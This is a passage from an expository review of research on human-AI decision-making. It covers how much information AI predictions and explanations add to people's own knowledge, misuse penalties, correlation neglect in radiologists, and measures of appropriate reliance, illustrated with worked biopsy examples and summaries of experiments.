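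Guo and colleagues reanalysed both experiments. They had to recreate the hotel-review explanations because the published data did not include the ones participants saw. The table gives their estimates of the behavioural value, which here is the change in accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
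| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Words for the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Words for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive, chosen by a person | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Words for the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Words for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
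| Beer reviews | Adaptive | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive, chosen by a person | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

People's decisions without an explanation account for the contrast with the human-complementary values. On the hotel reviews, those decisions were worth only about 0.1 to a rational agent, a fifth of the theoretic value, which left four fifths for an explanation to add. Heatmaps and similar reviews could each supply between 26% and 39% of that remainder by themselves. On the product reviews, once the agent had people's decisions, the independent part of every explanation was near zero, except for the highlighting of words for the AI's answer on book reviews.

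The product reviews also show why the theoretic value alone is not enough. For book reviews, the words supporting the AI's answer contained about half of the theoretic value. But people could judge most of the reviews correctly by reading them, so their decisions already reflected much of this information. Guo and colleagues conclude that their framework would have predicted the disappointing results before the experiment. They suggest first recording the decisions a few people make without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds the most to those decisions.

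An explanation could still help even if the independent part is small, which weakens this prediction. Guo and colleagues themselves argue that an explanation can also help people extract information from the features, and that gain belongs to the contextual part. A simpler reason to expect little improvement is that people shown the AI's confidence were already 89% accurate on beer reviews, so no explanation could have added more than 0.11.

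The larger gains on hotel reviews may also have come from people following the AI's label more often. The AI was right 87% of the time, while people who saw only its label were right 61.9% of the time, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often was likely to help, whether or not they learned anything about the review. Two results support this explanation. The random heatmap raised accuracy by 0.07 even though it gave participants no useful guidance, and the real heatmap improved accuracy only slightly when Lai and Tan showed it without the label.

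Still, some participants learned from the highlighted words. One reported looking for "my" and "I" because a fake review in the training examples contained many of them. Lai and Tan also found that people followed the AI more often with the real heatmap than with the random one. The human-complementary value can't separate these two causes, because it counts any useful information missing from people's decisions, including information in an AI label that they saw but did not follow.

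On the product reviews, the AI and the people were about equally accurate, so following the AI more often was unlikely to help. The comparison groups also differed, since only Bansal and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence. The reanalysis is consistent with the human-complementary account, but the experiments differed in too many ways for it to be a strong test.

### Auditing a language model

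Guo and colleagues also apply their measures to a task in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal computations of AI models. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test case, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue a piece of text. The auditor had to decide whether the continuation came from the model trained on toxic comments.

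The explanations used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each explanation described the one to five most important features in ordinary language. The theoretic value of these descriptions alone rose as features were added, up to three, and then levelled off. At that point, the input and output text could add only about 4% of the total theoretic value.

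Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, instead of human auditors to make the decisions with and without the explanations. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The last two features were nearly worthless to a rational agent, so the extra improvement shows how repeating information in another form can help an imperfect judge. Qwen's scores also stayed well below the benchmark, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that training or a better presentation could help the judge extract more information.

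These results may not carry over to people. Qwen also wrote the feature descriptions, and a human auditor might find them harder to use. Only the version with explanations told Qwen that it was a security analyst, so part of the improvement could come from that difference in the instructions.

The task also raises a problem for the upper bound. Proposition 1 requires the explanation to depend only on the features and the prediction. Here the state is which of two models produced the prediction. If the autoencoder reads the audited model's internal activity, identical texts could come with different explanations depending on the state. The explanation would then contain information that the text doesn't, and a benchmark based only on the text would be too low.

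Detecting toxic training data is also only a step towards doing something about it. Hullman suggests a more practical version of the task, in which the state is whether a fix based on the findings makes the model less toxic in later tests.

### Screening explanations with a trained model

Another way to choose explanations before an experiment is to simulate the participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues train a separate machine-learning model on the information that participants would see, together with the right answers, and then test it on new cases. The more accurate the model is with a given explanation, the more promising they consider that explanation.

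Chen and colleagues tested their simulation on three tasks. In one, the trained model had to predict an AI's output from the features of a case and an explanation. In another, it had to say whether the AI's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the third, it had to detect whether the AI's training data contained a systematic error, such as average values filled in for missing ones. When two explanations led to significantly different accuracy in the simulation, people's accuracy differed similarly.

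They do not claim to predict people's actual scores, since the trained model doesn't have human cognitive biases. They also advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences, because small ones may not carry over to people.

A rational agent who knows how the AI works can calculate its output from the features, so it scores perfectly on the first task with or without an explanation. The simulated participant, a trained model, has to learn this relation from a limited number of examples, and an explanation can make that easier. The simulation can therefore rank explanations even when participants see all the features. However, the ranking may depend on the type of model and the amount of training data, whereas the rational benchmark depends only on the decision problem.

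Guo and colleagues object to judging explanations only by how well they predict the answer. A statement of the AI's overall accuracy, for example, is the same for every case, so its independent theoretic value is zero. It can still help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge instead of the AI.

Such a statement had a large effect in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. Participants who saw the label alone were 61.9% accurate, while those told that the AI was about 87% accurate reached 74.6%, higher than with either explanation. But participants may not have used the number sensibly, because those falsely told that the AI was only 50% accurate also did better than those who saw the label alone.

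## Information the person does not already have

Following the AI more often was likely to help in the hotel-review experiment, but it would not necessarily help a physician who already reads the biopsy test correctly. Suppose one AI uses the same test and predicts disease whenever the result is positive. It is right for 80% of patients, but the physician gains nothing from it. Another AI uses only the blood marker and reports a disease risk of 0.49 or zero. Predicting the more likely state from that risk would be right for only 60% of patients, but the risk score reveals the marker, which raises the physician's score from 0.60 to 0.618.

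### Marginal value

The AI's usefulness to this physician depends on what it adds to the test. Write K for what the person knows and A for the AI's output. Amin and colleagues define the *marginal value* of the AI's information as

Δ(A | K) = R(K, A) − R(K),

the rational benchmark with both signals minus the benchmark with the person's knowledge alone. The *standalone value* is the ordinary value of information of the AI's output, R(A) − R(∅).

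Two signals are *substitutes* if together they are worth less than the sum of their standalone values, and *complements* if they are worth more. The table shows both kinds for a physician who already has the test result. The second test is as good as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors among the ill and among the healthy.

| Additional signal | Standalone value | Marginal value |
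|---|---|---|
| AI that reads the same test | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second, independent test | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Blood marker | 0 | 0.018 |

The second test adds little even though its errors are independent of the first test's. If the two results disagree, the probability of disease returns to 0.40, and the physician does no biopsy. Both tests come back positive for 28 patients in 100, of whom 25.6 have the disease. Biopsying only those 28 patients scores 0.616, compared with 0.60 for acting on one test.

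The same two tests become complements if the utility of no biopsy rises from 0.5 to 0.8. One positive result gives a probability of 0.73, which is now too low to justify a biopsy, so each test alone is worth nothing. Two positive results raise it to 0.91, which is high enough, and the pair is worth 0.032. Whether signals are substitutes or complements therefore depends on the utilities as well as the evidence. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards.

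### Two flags for a rare disease

One example of a very high ratio involves a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The physician and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Within each group, their flags are independent, perhaps because the physician relies on a bedside examination and the AI on laboratory records.

Out of 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 99,900 do not. The AI flags 70 of the ill patients and 999 of the healthy ones, so a patient it flags has the disease with probability 70/1,069, or about 6.5%. The probability is the same for a patient the physician flags. Both flag 49 of the ill patients but only about 10 of the healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has the disease with probability 49/59, or 83.1%.

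Suppose treating an ill patient gains one unit of utility and treating a healthy patient loses one, so treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of illness is above 50%. With one flag, the best action is to treat nobody, so the flag is worth nothing. With both flags, treating the 59 patients gains 49 units and loses 10, a net gain of 39 per 100,000 patients. Perfect information would gain 100 units.

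Measured by accuracy, the AI looks worse than a program that answers "healthy" for everyone. The AI is correct for 98.97% of patients, while the program would be correct for 99.9%.

The result depends on the AI's flags being independent of the physician's judgment. If the AI examined the same X-ray as the physician and made the same mistakes, its flag would leave the probability at 6.5%. Amin and colleagues give the example of a redundant X-ray reader, which may be valuable to a non-expert but nearly worthless to an expert. They conclude that benchmarks of AI performance can mislead anyone choosing an assistant, because a new model may have improved only at things its user already knows.

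### Past decisions as a stand-in for knowledge

Calculating the marginal value requires data on what the person knows, and most of a physician's knowledge is not in any dataset. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the person's past decisions instead. The paper also circulated as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. They reason that if people use a piece of information, their decisions will vary with it. If H is the record of those decisions and V is any signal, the *agent-complementary information value* is

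ACIV(V; H) = R(H, V) − R(H).

The human-complementary value of an explanation is based on the same subtraction. The agent can also be an AI, or a person and an AI together. If H is the AI's decisions and V is the person's, the formula gives the value of what the person adds to the AI. A low result means either that the signal has little to do with the state or that the agent already uses it.

Estimating the value of a complex signal requires two models, one that predicts the state from the decisions alone and one that predicts it from the decisions and the signal. For each case, the best action under each prediction is scored, and the signal's value is the average difference between the two scores. The predictions must be well calibrated, because the actions are chosen as if the predictions were true probabilities. The estimate also depends on the type of model used. In a check on chest X-rays,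 three types of model gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same images.

In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues analyze an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which 5,524 people judged how likely videos were to be deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They define the total available information as the information in all the recorded decisions and predictions and in seven hand-labelled features of the videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this total, and people's first answers contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their answers still contained only about 30%, so the answers reflected less than half of the information in the AI's predictions.

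People had more to gain than the AI did from attending to a flickering face, so an explanation might point out that feature. Showing people the AI's prediction reduced this gap only slightly and hardly changed the value of the other features. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied on the prediction without learning to use the features behind it.

A second demonstration compares five image models that detect cardiac dysfunction in chest X-rays. Each model added at least 20% of the total available information to the findings in radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to every model. A vision transformer added the most at every threshold, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is. As in the earlier X-ray illustration, a rule-based program extracted the findings from the reports.

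Guo and colleagues also looked at whether the measure predicts how much people improve, using data from 1,088 participants on four prediction tasks. On a task about art, the AI's complementary value, in units of squared error, was 0.177, and people's error fell by 0.058 after they saw the AI's advice. The corresponding figures were 0.163 and 0.037 for sarcasm, 0.115 and 0.014 for census data, and 0.092 and 0.034 for cities. They interpret this as a successful prediction, but the cities task had the lowest value and a larger improvement than the census task. Four tasks are also too few to establish a relationship.

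### When the stand-in fails

A person's knowledge may not show in their past decisions. In the rare-disease example, the physician's flag alone never justifies treatment, so a rational physician treats nobody. The treatment record would be the same for every patient and contain no information about the flag. The AI's complementary value over that record would therefore equal its standalone value, which is zero, although its true marginal value is 39 units per 100,000 patients.

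Recording probabilities instead of actions solves the problem in this case. A physician who reports 6.5% for flagged patients and 0.03% for the rest reveals exactly which patients were flagged. The deepfake data record probabilities, since participants gave their answers as percentages.

People can also have information that they don't use in their decisions, such as the AI label that some hotel-review participants saw but did not follow. If a physician reads every test correctly but out of habit never orders a biopsy, the test has a complementary value of 0.10 over those decisions, even though the physician would learn nothing new from seeing the result again.

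Signals can also be complements, which makes them hard to evaluate separately. In the nurse's case above, the patient is ill exactly when two readings disagree, so neither reading adds anything alone, and someone testing them one at a time would reject both. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework, uses the *Shapley value* to deal with this. A signal's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the signals could be added. If only accuracy counts, the two readings together raise the score from 0.5 to 1. Each adds 0 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The method still can't find a complement that nobody recorded.

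### Highlighting what people have missed

The complementary value is an average over all cases. To build explanations, Guo, Wu and colleagues needed a version for a single case, which they call the *instance-level* value, or ILIV. They take the cases with a given signal and calculate how much a rational agent would gain on them by using the signal in addition to people's past decisions.

For the physician who never orders a biopsy, a positive test has an instance-level value of 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. A negative test has a value of zero because it leaves the action unchanged. Weighting these values by the 44 positive and 56 negative tests per 100 patients recovers the average of 0.10. The formula also applies to an agent who receives the wrong signal. Mistaking a negative test for a positive one would lead to a biopsy with an expected utility of 0.14 instead of 0.50, a loss of 0.36.

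Ordinary SHAP divides an AI's prediction among the features of a case by averaging how much the prediction changes when each feature is added to various subsets of the others. Guo and colleagues' method, *ILIV-SHAP*, applies the same averaging to the instance-level value of the predictions made from those subsets. If an AI lowers its estimate of a house's price because the house is old, age would get a large SHAP score. But if people already lower their own guesses for old houses, age adds little to those guesses and would get a small ILIV-SHAP score.

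Guo and colleagues tested the method in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States, who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant saw six features of 12 houses and first guessed the prices alone, then revised the guesses with an AI's help. The researchers renamed two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales so that participants could not easily interpret them.

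Each participant worked with one of two AIs. One used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the first had a complementary value of 4.6 points, measured by the same percentage error, and the second only 2.0. Some participants saw just the prediction, some also saw SHAP scores, and some saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features that were most valuable under ILIV-SHAP. The highlights were based on other people's earlier guesses, not the participant's own.

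The table shows how far the AI's help reduced participants' average error, in percentage points of the house price.

| AI | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, adding the highlights improved on SHAP alone by about one point (p = 0.002), while SHAP alone was no better than the prediction alone. Participants who saw the highlights did not end up closer to the AI's prediction than those who saw only SHAP, so the improvement probably did not come just from following the AI more. The highlights may have helped people who did not know that "Feature Y" mattered.

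With the four-feature AI, however, participants improved least when they saw the highlights. Guo and colleagues did not report a test of that difference. The result suggests that highlighting can distract people when the AI has little to add.

The experiment gives weaker support to complementary value as a way of choosing an AI. Across all three displays, the six-feature AI reduced error by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The six-feature AI was better only with the highlights. The tests also treat each person's 12 guesses as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small. Guo and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they built the missing information into the task by disguising two features.

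### Training a language model to find complements

The group's next system, *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to read a document alongside an existing recommendation and list useful findings that the recommendation does not reflect. For example, it might read a radiology report alongside an image model's risk score.

They first use a language model to list the findings in the training documents and mark which ones appear in each. A regression then estimates the probability of each state given the findings and the recommendation. For every document, the training target is the smallest set of findings that most improves a rational agent's score over the recommendation alone, or an empty list if no set improves it enough. In a further round of training, the reward is proportional to the improvement, with no reward for a finding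 that is not in the document.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the system could recover known complements by building a recommendation that ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The system scored 0.67 and the best alternative 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identifying these findings perfectly in each report. On real X-rays, the findings the system identified raised the best achievable accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9%. A cardiologist and an internist who reviewed six cases between them mostly agreed with the system's findings, although the cardiologist noticed that it had missed one patient's history of heart problems.

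These findings complement the recommendation, but they may not be new to the reader, who may have the same document. Guo and colleagues argue that a reader who has the document may still miss which details matter. In one test, a language model used a paper and its human reviews to predict whether a conference had accepted the paper. Adding findings extracted from those same reviews raised the model's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%.

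In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether a chatbot's last reply in each of 28 conversations was toxic. The right answer was the majority vote of a large pool of annotators. All participants saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the votes of one demographic group within that pool. Each participant judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
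|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Findings from HypotheSAEs, a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Direct prediction from a fine-tuned model | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The 11-point gain is large, but the recommendation alone was right for 84.7% of the test conversations. Participants would have done much better by copying it than they did with any form of help, so the experiment does not show complementary performance. ComplLLM's findings also came with a short excerpt and a sentence of explanation, while the direct prediction was a bare label. Part of the gain may have come from giving people a reason they could compare with the text, rather than from the choice of information.

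## How a useful signal can make decisions worse

A signal that would help a rational agent can lower a person's score. In the biopsy example, the second, independent test raises a rational agent's score from 0.60 to 0.616, because the agent orders a biopsy only when both results are positive. A cautious physician might order a biopsy when at least one result is positive. Out of 100 patients, on average 60 then have a biopsy, and 38.4 of those have the disease. The other 40 patients contribute 0.5 each, so the physician scores 0.584, less than with one test.

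### Gain minus misuse

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into the value of the new information and the cost of using it badly. As before, K is what the person knows and A is the AI's output. Let B be the average utility the person achieves with both. Then

B − R(K) = Δ(A | K) − M, where M = R(K, A) − B.

The first term on the right is the marginal value of the AI's information. M is the *misuse penalty*, the gap between the best score possible with the signals and the score the person gets. For the cautious physician, the marginal value is 0.016 and the misuse penalty is 0.616 − 0.584 = 0.032, so the second test lowers the score by 0.016.

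This equation holds for any utility or loss, because it only adds and subtracts R(K, A). Amin and colleagues state their theorem for a narrower class, the *Bregman losses*, for which the penalty has a more useful form. Each Bregman loss comes from a strictly convex function φ:

L(y, d) = φ(y) − φ(d) − φ′(d)(y − d),

where y is the true state and d is the person's estimate. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, (y − d)². For every loss in this class, the best estimate is the average of the state given the signals.

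With squared error, let d* be that best estimate. Then

(y − d)² = (y − d*)² + 2(y − d*)(d* − d) + (d* − d)².

Given the signals, y − d* averages zero, so the middle term averages zero too. The first term is the rational agent's loss. The misuse penalty is therefore the average of (d* − d)², the squared distance between the person's estimate and the rational agent's. A researcher who can calculate d* can measure the penalty from people's estimates without waiting to learn the true states.

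Under squared error, every departure from the rational estimate increases the expected loss, even one that would not change a biopsy decision. Believing that a patient with a positive test has a 0.99 chance of disease, instead of 0.73, increases it by about 0.07.

### What this means for explanations

The theorem compares the person's score with R(K), the best score their own knowledge allows. Real people may fall short of that score even before they get help. Let B₀ and M₀ be the person's score and misuse penalty before a new signal arrives, and B₁ and M₁ the same quantities afterwards. The change in score is

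B₁ − B₀ = marginal value − (M₁ − M₀).

Now let the new signal be an explanation, for a person who already sees the features and the prediction. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that the marginal value is then zero, which leaves

B₁ − B₀ = M₀ − M₁.

From the two results together, we can infer that an explanation that adds no information can help only by shrinking the misuse penalty, and by at most M₀. For the physician with the unreadable test sheet, the penalty fell from 0.10 to zero when the software printed "positive" or "negative". Such an explanation can also do harm by raising the penalty, as the confusing heatmap did, from zero to 0.05, when it led a physician to cancel half of the biopsies.

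### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating the AI's view as independent of one's own when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a physician who has read an X-ray may feel more confident when an AI agrees, even though the AI read the same X-ray and the same shadow might have misled both.

To measure shared evidence, they imagine a pool of small pieces of evidence, or *cues*. The person has some of the cues and the AI has some. The *overlap coefficient* is

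λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has).

If λ is 0, all of the AI's evidence is new to the person. If λ is 1, the person already has all of it.

In their main model, the state is a number, such as the level of a substance in a patient's blood. Each cue is a noisy measurement of it, with normally distributed errors. The *precision* of a measurement is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means a better measurement. Let τ₀, τ_K and τ_A be the precisions of the prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. A person with correlation neglect knows all three precisions, but combines the evidence as if λ were 0:

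d = (τ₀ · prior mean + τ_K · person's measurement + τ_A · AI's measurement) / T,

where T = τ₀ + τ_K + τ_A. The expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the loss if the two sources really were independent. The second is the extra loss from overlap.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 10 and a precision of 1. The physician has two readings, 13 and 10, each with precision 1. The AI has only the first reading, so all its information overlaps with the physician's. The physician's best estimate is (10 + 13 + 10)/3 = 11. When the AI reports 13, a physician with correlation neglect counts that reading again and gets (10 + 13 + 10 + 13)/4 = 11.5.

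Over many patients, a physician working alone has an expected loss of 1/3, or 0.333. With the AI, the expected loss is 1/4 + 2/16 = 0.375. The AI gives the physician no new information, so the whole increase of 0.042 is misuse penalty.

The next table keeps the same precisions but varies the overlap. The loss with the AI equals 0.333, minus the marginal value, plus the misuse penalty.

| Overlap λ | Marginal value | Misuse penalty | Loss with the AI |
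|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.375 |

More overlap between the AI's evidence and the person's makes decisions worse because the AI adds less new information and the person counts more evidence twice. Here the AI helps only if the overlap is below two thirds.

Amin and colleagues suggest designing interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's evidence from what the person already has. With complete overlap, an explanation such as "this estimate uses only your first reading" could bring the loss back down to 0.333, but no lower.

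### When the person, the AI or both do best

The formula for the loss also shows how the best arrangement changes as the AI improves. Having the AI's output reduces the person's loss only if the AI's precision is above

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_K)(2λ − 1).

This threshold is negative when λ is below 1/2, so in that case even a weak AI helps. The AI alone does better than the person with the AI once its precision is above

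τ_auto = [τ_K − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_K − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_K(τ₀ + τ_K))] / (4λ).

As overlap grows, the first threshold rises and the second falls. They meet at

λ̄ = 1/2 + τ_K / (2(τ₀ + τ_K)).

Above λ̄, the person with the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the prior precision is 1 and the person's precision is 2, λ̄ is 0.83. The table gives an example of each regime for these values.

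| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ below 1/2), e.g. 0.25 | Never | AI precision below 5.27 | Above 5.27 |
| Intermediate (1/2 to λ̄), e.g. 0.6 | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 2.59 | Above 2.59 |
| High (above λ̄), e.g. 0.9 | Below 2 | Never | Above 2 |

In every row, the AI alone wins if it becomes precise enough, and Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves. A rational agent with both sources would never do worse than the AI alone, so this conclusion depends entirely on people continuing to misuse the AI's output. It rests on four assumptions:

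- The person goes on ignoring the overlap, however good the AI becomes.
- The person's own evidence does not improve.
- The overlap stays the same as the AI improves.
- The AI's precision can grow past the threshold.

Amin and colleagues discuss the first and third of these. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant if a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, but accept that new sensors or changes in how people work could alter it. They also say people may learn to use AI better, which would raise the threshold for automation.

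The fourth assumption can fail within their model, because the AI may not have access to some cues. Suppose the cues available to the AI have a total precision of 2. The physician already has a quarter of them, plus evidence with a precision of 1.5 from examining patients in person. The physician's total precision is then 2 and the overlap is 0.25, so the AI would need a precision of 5.27 to do better alone than the physician does with the AI. But its precision can't exceed 2. At that maximum, the physician and the AI each have a loss of 0.333 alone, while the physician with the AI has a loss of 0.24, even with correlation neglect.

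Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists whose hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. This doesn't show that correlation neglect fades with experience, because radiologists can follow the AI more often without allowing for the evidence they share with it.

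### An experiment with radiologists

The main evidence that experts make such errors with AI predictions comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised August 2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both, depending on the experimental condition.

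The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each finding, without an explanation. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. To establish the correct answers, five experienced chest radiologists judged every case. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 0.5.

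The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing cases with a finding from cases without one. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Yet their probabilities did not get significantly closer to the right answers. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought them 4.0% closer.

The average hides both gains and losses. The predictions improved radiologists' decisions when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened them when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure also did better with the predictions, while those already confident that a finding was absent did worse.

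Agarwal and colleagues measure error mainly by the absolute gap between the reported probability and the right answer. This is not a proper score, so even a rational agent could do worse on it after seeing an uncertain prediction. But they also estimated what a rational agent would have reported with the same information, and the AI's predictions reduced that agent's error. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the harm.

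To find out what went wrong, they used 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They fitted the equation

log-odds with the AI = b · (evidence in the AI's prediction) + d · (log-odds without the AI).

The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A rational agent would have b = d = 1 and would measure the evidence in the AI's prediction after allowing for what the radiologist already knew. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. On this account, they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and ignored its overlap with what they already knew.

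Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still gains something, because they move in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's prediction and what the radiologist already knows can move them in the wrong direction. For example, suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist notices a suspicious area on a patient's X-ray. Among patients with such an area, the AI usually gives a probability of 60% to those who have the finding and 30% to those who don't. If the AI gives this patient 30%, its prediction is evidence against the finding. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would take it as evidence for the finding, because 30% is higher than 10%.

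Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments were cases like this, in which ignoring the overlap reverses the direction of the evidence. In these cases, the AI's predictions increased the radiologists' gap from the right answer by 0.042, but would have reduced a rational agent's gap by 0.085. In another 25.1% of cases, ignoring the overlap preserved the direction of the evidence without exaggerating its strength, and the predictions reduced the radiologists' gap by 0.095.

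These patterns fit correlation neglect well, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence that the AI's predictions did not help on average. The researchers did not preregister the model comparison, which assumes that the probabilities radiologists reported without the AI capture all the evidence that both they and the AI had. The right answers are also expert opinions formed from the same X-rays and histories, though the main results held under several other ways of setting those answers.

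The two mistakes were costly enough that the researchers recommend leaving most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

### Newer tests

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the overlap model to choices between two answers, and allow for people who give the AI too little weight. Let β be the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI does harm only if

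λ > 1 − β/2.

Harm is possible once the overlap exceeds 0.5 if people give the AI full weight, but only above 0.75 if they give it half weight. Distrust therefore protects people who count evidence twice, but they also gain less from a strong AI. Correcting only one of these two mistakes could make their decisions worse.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that the researchers analysed, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o were 85.1% accurate, less than the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. The accuracy of workers with Llama did not differ significantly from that of Llama alone.

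The estimated weight was 0.285, close to the figure for radiologists, although the two models define the weight differently. At that weight, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap were above 0.86. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so the model predicts the large gain in accuracy.

A model of complete correlation neglect fitted these data much worse than one in which workers were partly aware of the overlap. But the overlap was too small to estimate how much of it the workers allowed for. The result therefore provides little evidence about tasks such as reading X-rays, where a person and an AI examine the same image.

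*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) raises doubts about the equation that Agarwal and colleagues fitted. In its experiment, 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. An AI then labelled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, each with one from before the advice and one from after.

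When the AI agreed with a belief that was already fairly strong, people on average hardly changed it. After "More likely Over 21", for example, the average change was indistinguishable from zero among people who had already put the probability above about 0.62. When the AI contradicted an extreme belief, people changed it much more. The equation from the radiologist study instead predicts small changes to extreme beliefs and larger changes to those in the middle. Two other models predicted the average response better. In one, people move part of the way to the nearest belief that is consistent with the advice, and don't move if their belief is already consistent with it.

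This pattern is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of correlation neglect, in which people treat agreement as new evidence and become more confident. But the comparison mainly tests the equation's form. When Kovach and colleagues dropped the assumption that people ignore overlap, the other two models still predicted better. Their AI also gave one of two verdicts, while the radiologists saw a probability, and people may respond differently to the two kinds of advice.

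## Following the AI too often and following it in the wrong cases

The misuse penalty measures how much a person loses by using an AI's output badly, but not what kind of mistake they make. A physician may follow the AI far too often, or may follow it about as often as they should but for the wrong patients. An explanation that corrects one of these mistakes may do nothing about the other.

### Judging people by the outcome

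Researchers usually call reliance on an AI *appropriate* if the person accepts its advice when the advice is right and rejects it when the advice is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) start from this definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, but they found little agreement on the exact measures across the 22 experiments they reviewed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a typical version. It looks at cases where the AI is wrong and the person first gave a different answer, and defines over-reliance as the share of those cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

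Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object that people have to act before they know the outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical features and the AI gives the same advice about both, but only one later defaults. By this definition, following the advice was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. In the biopsy example, a rational agent orders a biopsy for all 44 patients who test positive, and 12 of them turn out to be healthy. If an AI had recommended those biopsies, the agent would, by the same definition, have over-relied on it 12 times.

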